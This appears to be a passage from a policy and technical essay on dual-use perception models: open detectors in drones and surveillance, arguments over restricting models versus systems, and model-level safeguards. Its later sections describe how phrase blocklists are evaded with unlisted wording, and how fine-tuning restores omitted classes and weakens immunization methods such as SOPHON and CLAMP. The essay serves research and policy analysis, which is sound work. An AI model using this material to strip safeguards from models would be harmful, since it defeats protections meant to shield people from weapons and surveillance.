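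Neither Meduza nor The Insider names the model. Propane tanks are not a COCO category, so a developer probably fine-tuned a detector, probably an open one, on pictures of them. Both points are inferences. It is clearer that people chose the petrol station, that other people removed the radio link that would have let an operator call off the attack, and that the steering failed. Perception mattered because it let the drone fly without an operator.

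The Molniya's history also shows that a drone's airframe is a poor guide to how it selects targets. The version CSIS described followed whatever its operator had marked, while the one used at Zaporizhzhia a few months later selected a tank without an operator marking it.

Russia's Lancet attack drone may use software adapted from its maker's own civilian products instead of an open-weight model. The maker, ZALA Aero, sells civilian drones whose onboard software, called IRRA, spots fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that a feature called "Ira" takes over in the last moments of an attack. CSIS infers from the similar names that the Lancet and the civilian drones share software.

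This evidence is thin, and Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one well-known Lancet strike thought a human had flown the drone until impact. But if the inference holds, the civilian model that became a weapon component stayed within the company, so limits on releasing weights would not have affected it.

### Chips that both sides use

Almost all of these drones need a small computer that can run a neural network in flight, because jamming rules out a remote server. Investigators found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian robotics module that costs a few hundred dollars, in the Zaporizhzhia drones and in the V2U. Ukraine's German-made Vector reconnaissance drones carry a module from the same family, according to CSIS's study of Ukraine. Much like the person detector, the module can serve civilian or military purposes.

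In the Russia study, CSIS counted 705 components relevant to AI in a Ukrainian database of parts recovered from Russian drones. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Companies based in China made less than 9% of the total, although China is the main route for such parts into Russia. CSIS adds that finding a processor does not prove that the drone was autonomous.

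The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed the modules in The New York Times's photographs were its own. The company denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track each device through resellers.

### Labelled footage

Because the general models and the chips are available to everyone, an army's edge over its enemy comes mainly from its footage. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, no product on the market could pick out Russian equipment in drone video, so Avengers, a volunteer team that later joined the country's defence ministry, started by building the data. According to CSIS, the team wrote common labelling rules, assembled a large military dataset and built a separate test set that shows the same tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets.

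Small models trained on one kind of footage proved much more accurate than a single model for everything, but they went out of date because each side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Developers therefore have to retrain on recent footage, and a captured or copied model becomes less useful over time. A Russian counterpart, Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E, retrains a user's recognition networks on footage from that user's own drones.

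Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. No open-weight release contains comparable footage.

Project Maven took a similar approach earlier. The Pentagon set up the project in 2017 to sort drone video with machine learning, and it depended on a large effort to label military footage. Google said its role was to supply open-source object-recognition tools built on TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. After thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, the company announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and the project continued without Google. TensorFlow remained free to download, and Bychkov and colleagues used it for two of their three military detectors.

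### Cameras that watch people

Evidence on surveillance is harder to get than evidence on targeting, partly because opponents can't recover and examine a camera network as they can a crashed drone. Police forces buy systems that display alerts, and outsiders seldom learn which detector produced them. Suppliers also have reasons not to disclose surveillance work, and Garcia and Katirai found that some conference sponsors do not disclose it.

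*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) used language models to identify the tasks that computer-vision papers address. It counted six tasks as visual surveillance: recognising faces, matching people across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, dealt with at least one of these tasks.

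Acharya and colleagues' 5.5% is far below the share in Kalluri and colleagues' study, mostly because the two teams counted different things. Acharya and colleagues excluded object detection and other general-purpose tasks. Common tasks of this kind appeared in about half of the 68,400 computer-vision papers from 2019. The 5.5% therefore covers only research aimed specifically at watching people, not the research that produced the detectors discussed here. It is a lower bound on the share of research relevant to surveillance, and it does not estimate how many cameras run on open models.

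Developers make a detector useful for following people by adding the ability to match them across cameras. In the same data, papers on this task rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, faster than the field as a whole, and researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 56% of them over the period.

The best example of a camera system documented in code is Frigate, a free, open-source recorder for home and business security cameras. It comes with a general detector pretrained on COCO's categories and tracks people by default, with no fine-tuning needed. The rest of the software turns the detector into a surveillance tool by storing clips, letting the owner mark zones and sending alerts.

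Aly and ElAarag's road-crossing controller has much the same core of an open YOLO detector and an off-the-shelf tracker. To follow individuals with it, a city would have to store the tracks and match people between cameras. The integrator and the operator choose whether to do this, and neither step needs a different detector.

Ukraine is a reported case at national scale. Before working on drone video, the Avengers team collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian equipment. It took locations from the footage's metadata. CSIS does not say which general model the team started from.

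The system depended on where the cameras were. Once Russian forces left northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely along the highways, the road footage and the models trained on it became much less useful. A police force that wanted to follow cars would also need road cameras and models trained on their footage, but these would stay useful because the people it tracked would keep using the roads.

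Acharya and colleagues recount reports that Chinese security forces in Xinjiang use face recognition to monitor 13 million Uyghurs through a platform that combines data from many sources, but they do not identify the models. An open-weight model could match the faces, but the capacity to monitor a whole population comes from the cameras, the register of faces and a police force with few limits on its powers.

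Commercial camera companies can also move into military work without releasing any weights. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) describes a Ukrainian company that got rich on pet cameras and now equips attack drones with image recognition.

Skydio, an American drone maker, began in 2014 with consumer software that followed athletes. CSIS reports that the company has since adapted that software to detect vehicles and other targets for military reconnaissance, and has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. Its current model also serves commercial and public-safety customers. Skydio develops its vision models in-house, so a rule about open weights would not have affected this adaptation.

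The claim that police and border systems use open-weight detectors is still an inference, though a reasonable one, because the detectors are free and small companies have little reason to train their own from scratch. Larger suppliers can afford to train their own, as Skydio does, and may prefer to, either for control over accuracy or to avoid licence terms. The inference is therefore stronger for a cheap camera with alerts than for a national border programme.

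### Where the added capability came from

The table compares the cases. "Not named" means the accounts of a system do not identify its general model, which may or may not have been open-weight.

| Case | General model used | What was added | Layer the addition came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv-Mohyla thesis | YOLOv8, smallest version | Labels for tanks and other armour | Training data and fine-tuned model | Documented |
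| Kyiv detector comparison | YOLO, Faster R-CNN and SSD designs | Images of military objects | Training data and fine-tuned model | Documented |
| Ukrainian final-approach guidance | Not named, and perhaps none | Following a target that the pilot chose | Integrated system | Reported |
| V2U drone | YOLOv5 | Further training and flight without a radio link | Fine-tuned model, chip and integrated system | Reported |
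| Mass-produced Molniya | None needed | Following a patch that stands out | Integrated system | Reported |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Not named | A propane-tank category and the choice of petrol station | Fine-tuned model and operator | Reported; open weights inferred |
| Lancet | ZALA Aero's own software | Larger sets of target images | Training data | Inferred |
| Project Maven | Google's open-source recognition tools | Labelled drone video | Training data | Reported |
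| Frigate | Detector pretrained on COCO | Recording, zones and alerts | Integrated system | Documented |
| Road-crossing controller | YOLOv12 | Three kinds of vulnerable pedestrian, and signal control | Fine-tuned model and integrated system | Documented |
| Ukraine's road cameras | Not named | Roadside footage and equipment labels | Sensor and training data | Reported |
| Xinjiang platform | Not named | Camera network and register of faces | Sensor and operator | Reported; open weights unknown |
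| Skydio drones | The company's own models | Detection of military targets, including in infrared | Training data and fine-tuned model | Reported |
| Police and border cameras | Probably open-weight in cheaper systems | Camera networks, stored tracks and matching | Integrated system and operator | Inferred |

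## The argument for restricting systems instead of models

In most of the cases above, the harmful part of a system came from labelled footage, a camera network or an operator's decision, and the builders could have swapped the general model for another. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about AI in general in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They write mainly about language models and about misuse, which for them runs from bioterrorism to cheating on homework. Their argument has four steps:

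1. Whether an output is harmful depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model lacks that context.
3. A limit built into the model will therefore block harmless uses and miss harmful ones.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model.

The main example for this argument is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email whose link leads to a malicious page. The model that drafts the email never receives the page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

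### Harm depends on context

This is easy to accept for a detector, since the same box can time a crossing signal or guide a strike.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse or copyrighted text that a model has memorised. A bounding box or a pair of coordinates is not a problem in itself. They withdrew a more relevant exception, for sexual images made without the subject's consent, after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They still think many developers are right to block all nudes, because that burdens legitimate users far less than blocking all emails would.

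An ethnicity classifier is a similar case, because it has so few legitimate uses that little is lost by withholding it. So even if harm always depends on context, restricting the model can still be worthwhile, depending on how much legitimate use the restriction would prevent.

### The model lacks the context

A written request to a chatbot may hint at the user's purpose, whereas a detector receives only an image, sometimes with a typed phrase that names what to find but rarely reveals why.

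The main objection is that someone else can supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) agrees that the content of a request often cannot show whether it is harmful, but argues that the user's identity can. In the proposed design, a question about virology activates a separate part of the model, and the system stops the model if the user lacks clearance for virology. A drone-geolocation service could use the same check to admit certified search teams.

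Some context is also in the picture itself. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how precisely a model should locate a photo, given what the photo shows. They could read the appropriate level of detail from the model's internal activity before it answered, even when the answer then revealed too much. They used that signal to steer four models' answers towards the right level, with only modest changes in general ability. But the signal reflects what is in the photo, not who is asking, so it would be the same for a stalker and a worried family who upload the same picture of a missing woman.

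Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting a model can review the hundreds of requests an account has made and trace a real attack back to those requests. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model.

User checks and account reviews need a host between the user and the model. Steering needs one too, or users could switch it off. Someone who runs a downloaded detector on their own computer has no account and no host. The objections therefore show that a developer who hosts a model can have the context to tell good uses from bad, but not that the weights alone are enough to do so. This makes the hosted service the place for a restriction.

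### Limits on the model are blunt

If a developer removed "person" from a detector's categories, the crossing camera and the rescue drone would stop working. The mass-produced Molniya would be unaffected because it uses no detector. Anyone with a few thousand labelled pictures could also restore the category by fine-tuning the model.

That limit is badly chosen, though, and better ones exist. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and O'Keefe sees no use in blanket statements that rule out either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that one measure at the model level can be more reliable than requiring every downstream developer to build an overlapping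 safeguard. Its examples are stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data and from generating prohibited content.

The training that stops *SAM 3* from matching slurs is a small example of restricting a perception model itself. Hardly anyone loses a legitimate use, and every product built on the unaltered weights has the same protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they say defences belong "primarily" outside the model and that aligning models is not useless. They and O'Keefe disagree mostly about how many exceptions there are. For detectors the number looks small, because most of the objects that weapons and surveillance systems are used to find are things that other people also need to find.

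### Defences belong outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor want defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. The equivalents for a detector would be limits on camera networks, on police procedure and on what a detection may trigger in a weapon.

Phishing is a favourable example for restricting systems, because the email provider stands between the attacker and the victim and wants to stop the attack. When a security service tracks dissidents, it both operates the system and misuses it, and the integrator builds what the service orders. No third party stands between the service and the dissidents, who cannot put a filter on the state's cameras. A rule for operators therefore works only if the state is willing to apply it to itself.

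In war, victims can defend themselves by jamming a drone's radio link, but onboard vision lets the drone finish its attack without that link. This makes the advice to strengthen such defences harder to follow. Nets and gunfire still work, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences can place large burdens on everyone else.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting what companies may release would still be a mistake. Such limits burden people who did not cause the harm, and they rely on a single chokepoint that one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. Their best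 evidence is from computer security, where defenders adopted the automated tools for finding software flaws that attackers could also use, and had better access to their own systems.

The chokepoint argument applies strongly to detectors, which are free, small and interchangeable. The resilience argument applies much less, because someone followed by a camera network gains nothing from having a detector of their own. If the state operates the system and misuses it, there may be no one to enforce rules on the system, and rules on the model have no bottleneck to act on. Outsiders then have to put pressure on the companies that sell the state its equipment.

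### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, accept that context matters and that developers often lack it, but still defend some restrictions on capabilities. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means, misuses them and causes harm, and other people respond. Society can therefore limit access to the means, reduce the harm, or punish the culprit and change the rules afterwards.

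If a police force identifies protesters from video, limiting the means could involve withholding the face-matching model, the cameras or the gallery of named faces. A rule requiring the police to delete footage within a day would reduce the harm. A court could punish the officers afterwards.

Anderljung and Hazell expect later measures to be better targeted, because by then more is known about what somebody did. They argue that a restriction on capabilities is warranted when three conditions hold:

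- Measures at other stages fall short. States try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons partly because defending against one is so difficult.
- The potential harm is high, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. Their example of harm outweighing benefit is DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothing in photos.
- A targeted restriction exists, which leaves legitimate uses mostly alone.

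Their term "capabilities" covers models, chips, data and ingredients unrelated to AI. One of their examples is the geofence, a preset boundary at which a commercial drone stops and hovers. It limits a finished product, so it counts as a system-level restriction here. Their conditions are about how early in the chain to act, and there may be a good case for acting early without restricting the general model.

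A person detector in a weapon meets the first two conditions, because the harm is death, which no court can reverse. Restricting the model itself fails the third, because any limit on the weights also affects the crossing camera. A targeted restriction becomes possible only when somebody connects the detector to steering and an explosive.

Face recognition also meets the first two conditions in its worst uses. Anderljung and Hazell cite a UN report's finding that China's persecution of the Uyghurs, in which face recognition plays a part, may amount to crimes against humanity. The victims cannot expect a remedy from the state that persecutes them. Whether face recognition meets the third condition depends on what the restriction covers. The network that compares two faces also unlocks phones, but searching a gallery of strangers is a separate service that needs a large database.

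In the United States, the best-known service of this kind is Clearview AI, which scraped billions of pictures from social media. According to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer for lawmakers, American police had run nearly a million searches with it by 2023. A rule could require such a company to vet its customers and log their searches without affecting people's phones.

The case for building a limit into a general model is strongest for photo geolocation. Being located can severely harm someone in hiding, and stalking laws usually apply after the stalker has found the address. Chen and colleagues' method is reasonably targeted because it can make a model give a city instead of a street while leaving most of its other abilities intact. The models that located photos best in Jiang and colleagues' comparison were also general models that Google and OpenAI host, so users of those services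 could not simply remove the limit. Journalists would lose some precision, and a determined stalker could turn to a less accurate open model.

### The tradeoff in invented numbers

Almost any measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff. They express it as the product of two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

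Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The paper at one point defines the targetedness ratio upside down, but its formula and reasoning both require the version used here. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the totals and leaves the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. A result above 1 means the measure does more good than damage.

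The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 integrators use a general detector and 50 of them build something harmful. A model-level limit, such as a weaker public version, stops 20 of the 50 and burdens 3,000 others. If a government instead requires licences for 300 sensitive products, it stops 35 of the 50 and burdens the other 265 applicants.

| | Model-level limit | Licence for 300 products |
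|---|---|---|
| Harmful integrators stopped | 20 of 50 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Legitimate integrators burdened | 3,000 of 9,950 (30.2%) | 265 of 9,950 (2.7%) |
| Share of harmful caught ÷ share of legitimate caught | 1.3 | 26 |
| Legitimate integrators burdened per harmful one stopped | 150 | 7.6 |

Suppose the average harmful system does ten times as much harm as the average legitimate product does good, and either measure removes a tenth of the value of each product whose firm it burdens. If one legitimate product is worth one unit, the model-level limit prevents 200 units of harm and removes 300 units of value, a tradeoff of 0.67. The licence prevents 350 and removes 26.5, a tradeoff of 13. Even if the licence removed the whole value of all 265 products, it would still prevent more harm than the value it removed.

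The result depends on the regulator identifying 300 products that include 35 of the 50 harmful ones. A camera that times crossings and one that follows people can look alike on an application form. If the 300 included only ten harmful products, the licence would burden 29 legitimate firms for each harmful one it stopped. That is worse than 7.6 but much better than 150.

Now suppose that 40 of the 50 harmful integrators are states, or firms working for them, and that the licensing rule exempts them, as rules on AI often exempt the military. If the licence again stops 70% of the remaining ten, it stops seven integrators and leaves 43 operating. It still burdens 265 firms, about 38 for each one stopped.

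Whether a model-level limit now does better than the licence depends on whether the states need that particular model. If they do, the limit still stops 20 harmful systems. At the assumed level of harm, its losses still exceed the harm it prevents, but it does better than the licence if the average harmful system does more than about 21 units of harm. Surveillance of a whole population could easily exceed that.

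If the states can download another detector or train their own, the limit stops only four of the ten private firms and burdens 750 firms for each one it stops. The licence is then the better choice at any level of harm. Evidence from the war suggests that the states can do this.

Counting integrators also hides how much harm remains. If each state does ten times the harm of a private firm, the total equals the harm of 410 private firms, and the exempting licence removes the harm of seven, or less than 2%. The licence would still have a respectable ratio, because Anderljung and Hazell's formula compares harm prevented with value lost and leaves out the harm that a measure doesn't prevent.

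### Free substitutes and marginal risk

The model-level limit can stop 20 integrators only if they cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want evaluators to measure the marginal risk of each release. They and their co-authors found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual sexual images.

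The main problem with restricting a single general detector is that it would stop almost nobody. Bychkov and colleagues' comparison suggests that general detectors are close substitutes, so people who were denied one could switch to another for free. Legitimate developers could switch just as easily, so the restriction wouldn't burden them much either.

*SAM 3* had weaker substitutes, which makes its marginal risk higher for users who want to search for many things without training anything.

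Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss the total increase in risk across a series of releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, warns that small increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. If ten successive free detectors each improve on the last by 5%, the tenth is 63% better than the starting point, though no single release looks important. The marginal risk test can justify releasing one more person detector today, but it would not have justified releasing the first.

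Evaluators also seldom measure how much risk a model adds beyond existing tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but reports that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with such tools. For detectors, the comparison would be fairly easy because competing detectors are free and the usual scores are public.

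### The cheapest place to prevent a harm

Law and economics offers another way to choose between layers. Under the least-cost avoider principle, which goes back to the American judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, the party who could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost should pay for it. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of a diver and a swimmer about to collide in a pool. Only one of them has to move, and if whoever can do so more easily is liable, the other doesn't have to.

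When a false face match leads to a wrongful arrest, the police are the cheapest avoider. They could prevent the arrest by requiring other evidence first, whereas the developer would have to make a model that never errs. For unintended harms, the cheapest avoider will usually be the integrator or the operator, because they know what the system is for.

The principle gives less help with misuse, since liability only influences people who want to avoid paying. The security service that follows dissidents could stop at almost no cost, but it wants to follow them and may be immune from lawsuits. The duty then has to fall on the party that can prevent the harm at the next-lowest cost and will respond to liability, which may be the company that sells the system.

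Liability can fail even for accidents. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that if the parties don't know which of them is the cheapest avoider, each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other, because one party's care lowers the expected liability of both. Both then take too little care. A fine for breaking a safety rule avoids this problem because it applies whether or not an accident follows. Their model assumes an ideal regulator and parties who are strangers and cannot bargain. A developer and an integrator can agree on duties in a licence, but someone who downloads free weights is close to a stranger to the developer.

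The lack of knowledge this argument depends on is also common in AI. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users best understand how they will use a system but may not know the limitations that developers found earlier, so no one has full information. That favours product safety rules backed by fines over relying on lawsuits to decide who was responsible.

Restricting systems instead of models can still leave the developer with some duties. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) find in *Sharing Residual Liability* that splitting losses between parties is sometimes better than putting them all on one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties in an AI supply chain can each reduce a harm, any party that the rules do not hold responsible will invest too little in preventing it. The developer of a detector, for example, can easily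 publish the detector's error rates on aerial images, and could reasonably be required to do so.

### Starting from the harm

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang find many of the criticisms of model-level rules convincing, but they object to checking any component in isolation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, they compare this to the response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans. The government blamed the levees and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although the nearly 1,400 deaths were also due to depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure.

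Advocates of restricting systems would start with the harm and trace it back through the people, procedures and machines that together produced it. Behind a wrongful arrest, there might be an officer who made the arrest, a supervisor who accepted a match as sufficient grounds, software that returned the closest face although the real suspect was not in the gallery, and a blurred photo. A better model would help with one or two of these. Having an officer check the match would help less than it seems, because people tend to trust AI systems more than they should, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A rule requiring independent evidence would stop a match alone from leading to an arrest, whichever model the police had bought.

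Mulligan, Marda and Wang also identify cases where restrictions belong on the model or its training data. Sexual images made without consent are harmful in themselves, so developers should test and filter for them. Those who compile the training images are better placed than model developers to remove real abuse images, because one clean-up covers every model trained on the collection. Organisations that work with victims know which images to remove.

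They recommend that whoever deploys a system assess the harms of that particular use, with help from outside experts, instead of every risk AI might pose. This suits perception models well. A city that buys a crossing camera can find out whether it stores footage or matches people between junctions, but Ultralytics could not do the same for every use of YOLO.

Their example, though, relied on a White House that wanted to stop the abuse, companies that made voluntary commitments, and federal laws that let victims sue and required websites to remove images. In Xinjiang, the government running the surveillance controls every place where the same exercise would suggest acting. Other governments can act only on what it buys from abroad.

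## Safeguards inside the model and control through hosted access

Companies that sell to such a government from abroad can still choose what to sell and in what form. The developer of a perception model can alter it before release to make the weights less useful for certain purposes, or keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send in images. An alteration has to withstand attempts to restore the missing ability by people who have the weights, for as long as copies exist. Hosting avoids that problem, but it affects only customers who need the hosted model.

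### Leaving a class out of training

The simplest change is to train the model without the objects that worry its developer. COCO is an accidental test of this, because it has no category for tanks, and Solovei fine-tuned a model on public pictures to add one.

The safeguard is weak because the network's features may still separate an omitted class from everything else. Features are the list of numbers that most of the network computes from an image. A small final part, the head, turns them into labels, and leaving a class out keeps it out of the head.

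Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, measured how much remains. They trained networks without some classes, froze the features, and then trained a simple new classifier on those features using labelled examples of the missing classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, the new classifier recognised 75.5% of images from the missing classes, compared with 4.6% when it used the features of an untrained network. Recovery was higher for more accurate models, so the safeguard weakens as general models improve.

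A model without a class may give objects of that class another label instead of ignoring them. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) shows that a model retrained without pictures of dogs may label a dog as a cat or a cow. A model without a tank class would probably label a tank as a truck, and a drone that follows whatever box its pilot picks does not need the correct label.

Adding a removed class back to a detector reduces its performance on other classes only slightly. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025), a YOLOv8 detector adapted to recognise kinds of fruit kept its performance on COCO's everyday objects.

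A stricter developer could remove the images as well as the labels. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on limiting what general models can do, that such filtering works only if the developer finds nearly every item that contributes to the ability. Even then, a model may derive the unwanted material from harmless data. Some studies they review describe filtering as an important part of building models that resist tampering, but others found that a model with no trace of the unwanted material is harder to control later because its internal representation of that material is poor.

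Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it later released. According to The Next Web's October 2026 report, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain between the two models. The rest of the gain presumably came from general improvement in skills such as programming, which developers would not want to remove.

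### Blocking phrases

The developer of an open-vocabulary model could make it return nothing for certain phrases, as *SAM 3* does for slurs. Removing classes is not possible because the model has no fixed list of them.

Doing the same for military targets would take a very long list, because each target can be described in many ways. To improve *SAM 3*'s accuracy, for example, *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf language model to expand each class name into a set of prompts, with synonyms, British and American spellings, singulars and plurals, and short descriptions of the object's attributes. A developer could write a blocklist in the same way, but a user could get round it with a single working phrase that the developer missed. It helps a little that *SAM 3* does not support complex text queries, as Carion and colleagues state in the model card.

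A longer list of banned words also blocks more legitimate searches. "Tracked vehicle" includes excavators, and a safety inspector might want to count propane tanks, the reported target in Zaporizhzhia. A word filter also has no effect when a user draws a box around an example instead of typing.

How long a block lasts depends on where it is placed. Anyone who downloads a model can delete a filter that runs as separate code in front of it. A refusal trained into the weights is harder to remove, though further training may undo it. In a hosted service, the filter stays in place and the provider can see who repeatedly triggers it. Blocking inside released weights therefore suits phrases that hardly anyone has a good reason to use.

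### Training the weights to resist fine-tuning

Since fine-tuning undoes most of these measures, some researchers have tried to make fine-tuning itself fail. An earlier idea, non-transferable learning, trains a model to do badly on a chosen set of images while still doing well on its own task. One version does this partly by pushing the features of the chosen images away from those of the images for the model's own task. These methods address only the model as released, not what happens after someone fine-tunes it.

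*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train a model's weights so that fine-tuning them for a harmful task would fail. The aim stated in its subtitle is only to raise the cost of harmful uses.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the idea to image models. They named their method after the alien supercomputer that sabotages human technology in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The protected model should keep its original ability, but fine-tuning it on a restricted task should cost at least as much as training a new model from scratch. In words, the training minimises this quantity:

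− (average error on the restricted task after fine-tuning) + μ × (average error on the original task)

The minus sign makes a large error after somebody else's fine-tuning count as success, and μ sets how much the original task matters. No formula gives the error after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is itself a long calculation. The method rehearses it instead:

1. Start from an ordinary pretrained model.
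2. Pick a fine-tuning recipe at random. It sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, how many images the copy trains on at a time, and whether to reset the model's last layer.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 50 steps on images from the restricted task, as an adversary would.
4. After each step, test the copy on other images from that task and add up the errors.
5. Adjust the original weights in the direction that makes this total worse. (An exact calculation would have to work back through all 50 steps, so Deng and colleagues use an approximation.)
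6. Train the original weights on a batch from the original task, to repair any damage.
7. Repeat the cycle 800 times.

Step 5 needs an unusual measure of error. With the standard measure, the push on the score of the correct label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If a developer reverses the push to make the model worse, it grows from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.9 when p is 0.1, and training becomes unstable. Deng and colleagues use a measure whose push has size p, so it shrinks as the model gets worse.

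That measure needs labelled examples and suppresses one task at a time. For example, a developer could suppress sorting faces by race without affecting other uses of face images. An alternative needs no labels and pushes the model towards giving every answer the same probability, which suppresses every task on the images it is applied to. Neither suits drone images. The alternative would hinder rescue teams as much as armies, and the first would have to preserve the model's ability to detect people, which both groups need.

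In the main experiment, the team trained a classifier on ten easy categories of photo and tried to block its use on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the training images (epochs). Random guessing would score 10%.

| Starting point for the adversary | Accuracy on the restricted task |
|---|---|
| Random weights (training from scratch) | 62.7% |
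| Ordinary pretrained model | 84.8% |
| Model protected by non-transferable learning | 84.4% |
| Model protected by SOPHON | 15.2% |

The protection cost a little on the original task, where accuracy fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

An adversary who trained the model for longer did better. With three of the five common training algorithms the team tried, accuracy rose late in the run. After 30 more epochs, two of the three had reached 78.8% and 75.6%, while results with the third varied widely from run to run. The team estimates that this adversary ends up 10 to 13 points ahead of training from scratch, for about ten times the effort. One of the two successful algorithms was the one used in the rehearsals, but the rehearsals lasted 50 steps and the longer run about 12,500.

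### Successors and their limits

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, dropped the rehearsal and made the restricted task slow to learn. They consider an adversary who keeps the features fixed and trains only a new final layer. The speed of this training depends on the condition number, a ratio that measures how unevenly the training problem responds to changes in different directions. Their method raises this number for the restricted task and lowers it for the ordinary one. Each of the adversary's training steps multiplies the remaining squared distance from the best solution by at most 1 − 1/(condition number). With a condition number of 10, at most about 0.5% of the squared distance remains after 50 steps. With 1,000, as much as 95% can remain.

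One restricted task, Country211, is to name the country where a photo was taken, so it is a small test of resistance to geolocation. On a vision transformer, a common kind of image network, the condition number for that task grew about 21-fold, while the condition number for the ordinary task fell by 30%. Accuracy on ordinary photos rose from 81.8% to 83.2% on the vision transformer but fell from 68.2% to 65.0% on ResNet18, an older and smaller network.

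Zheng and colleagues also show that, for linear models, the effect depends on the restricted images varying in different ways from the ordinary ones. If both vary in exactly the same ways, no features can make one task hard and the other easy. Aerial pictures of tanks and of lorries probably vary in similar ways. The method also slows only step-by-step training. When the error is squared, as in their theory, an adversary can usually calculate the best final layer directly.

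Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, addressed the vulnerability to long training runs that Deng and colleagues had found. Their method, CLAMP, tries to make each harmful update smaller than the one before, so that total progress is limited however long the adversary continues. They report success on image classification, image generators and language models. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* instead tries to trap the adversary's training in a poor solution, on the grounds that the condition-number approach does not guarantee lasting protection.

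Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four such methods, including CLAMP and the condition-number method. Two of their four image-classification tasks involved recognising models of car. Protection weakened whenever the adversary's data, training settings or starting point differed from what the defender had assumed, and in some cases the protected model relearned the task as well as the unprotected one. Preparing for some of these differences in advance did not restore the protection. Chris Thomas co-authored both this study and the CLAMP paper, so the test is unlikely to be biased against CLAMP.

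*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a newer method, BECON, on language models and concludes that it slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

The experiments by Deng, Zheng, Sarker, Li and their colleagues cover classifiers, image generators and, in two cases, language models. None tests a detector, so how well these methods would work on YOLO is a guess.

### Why perception models are hard to protect

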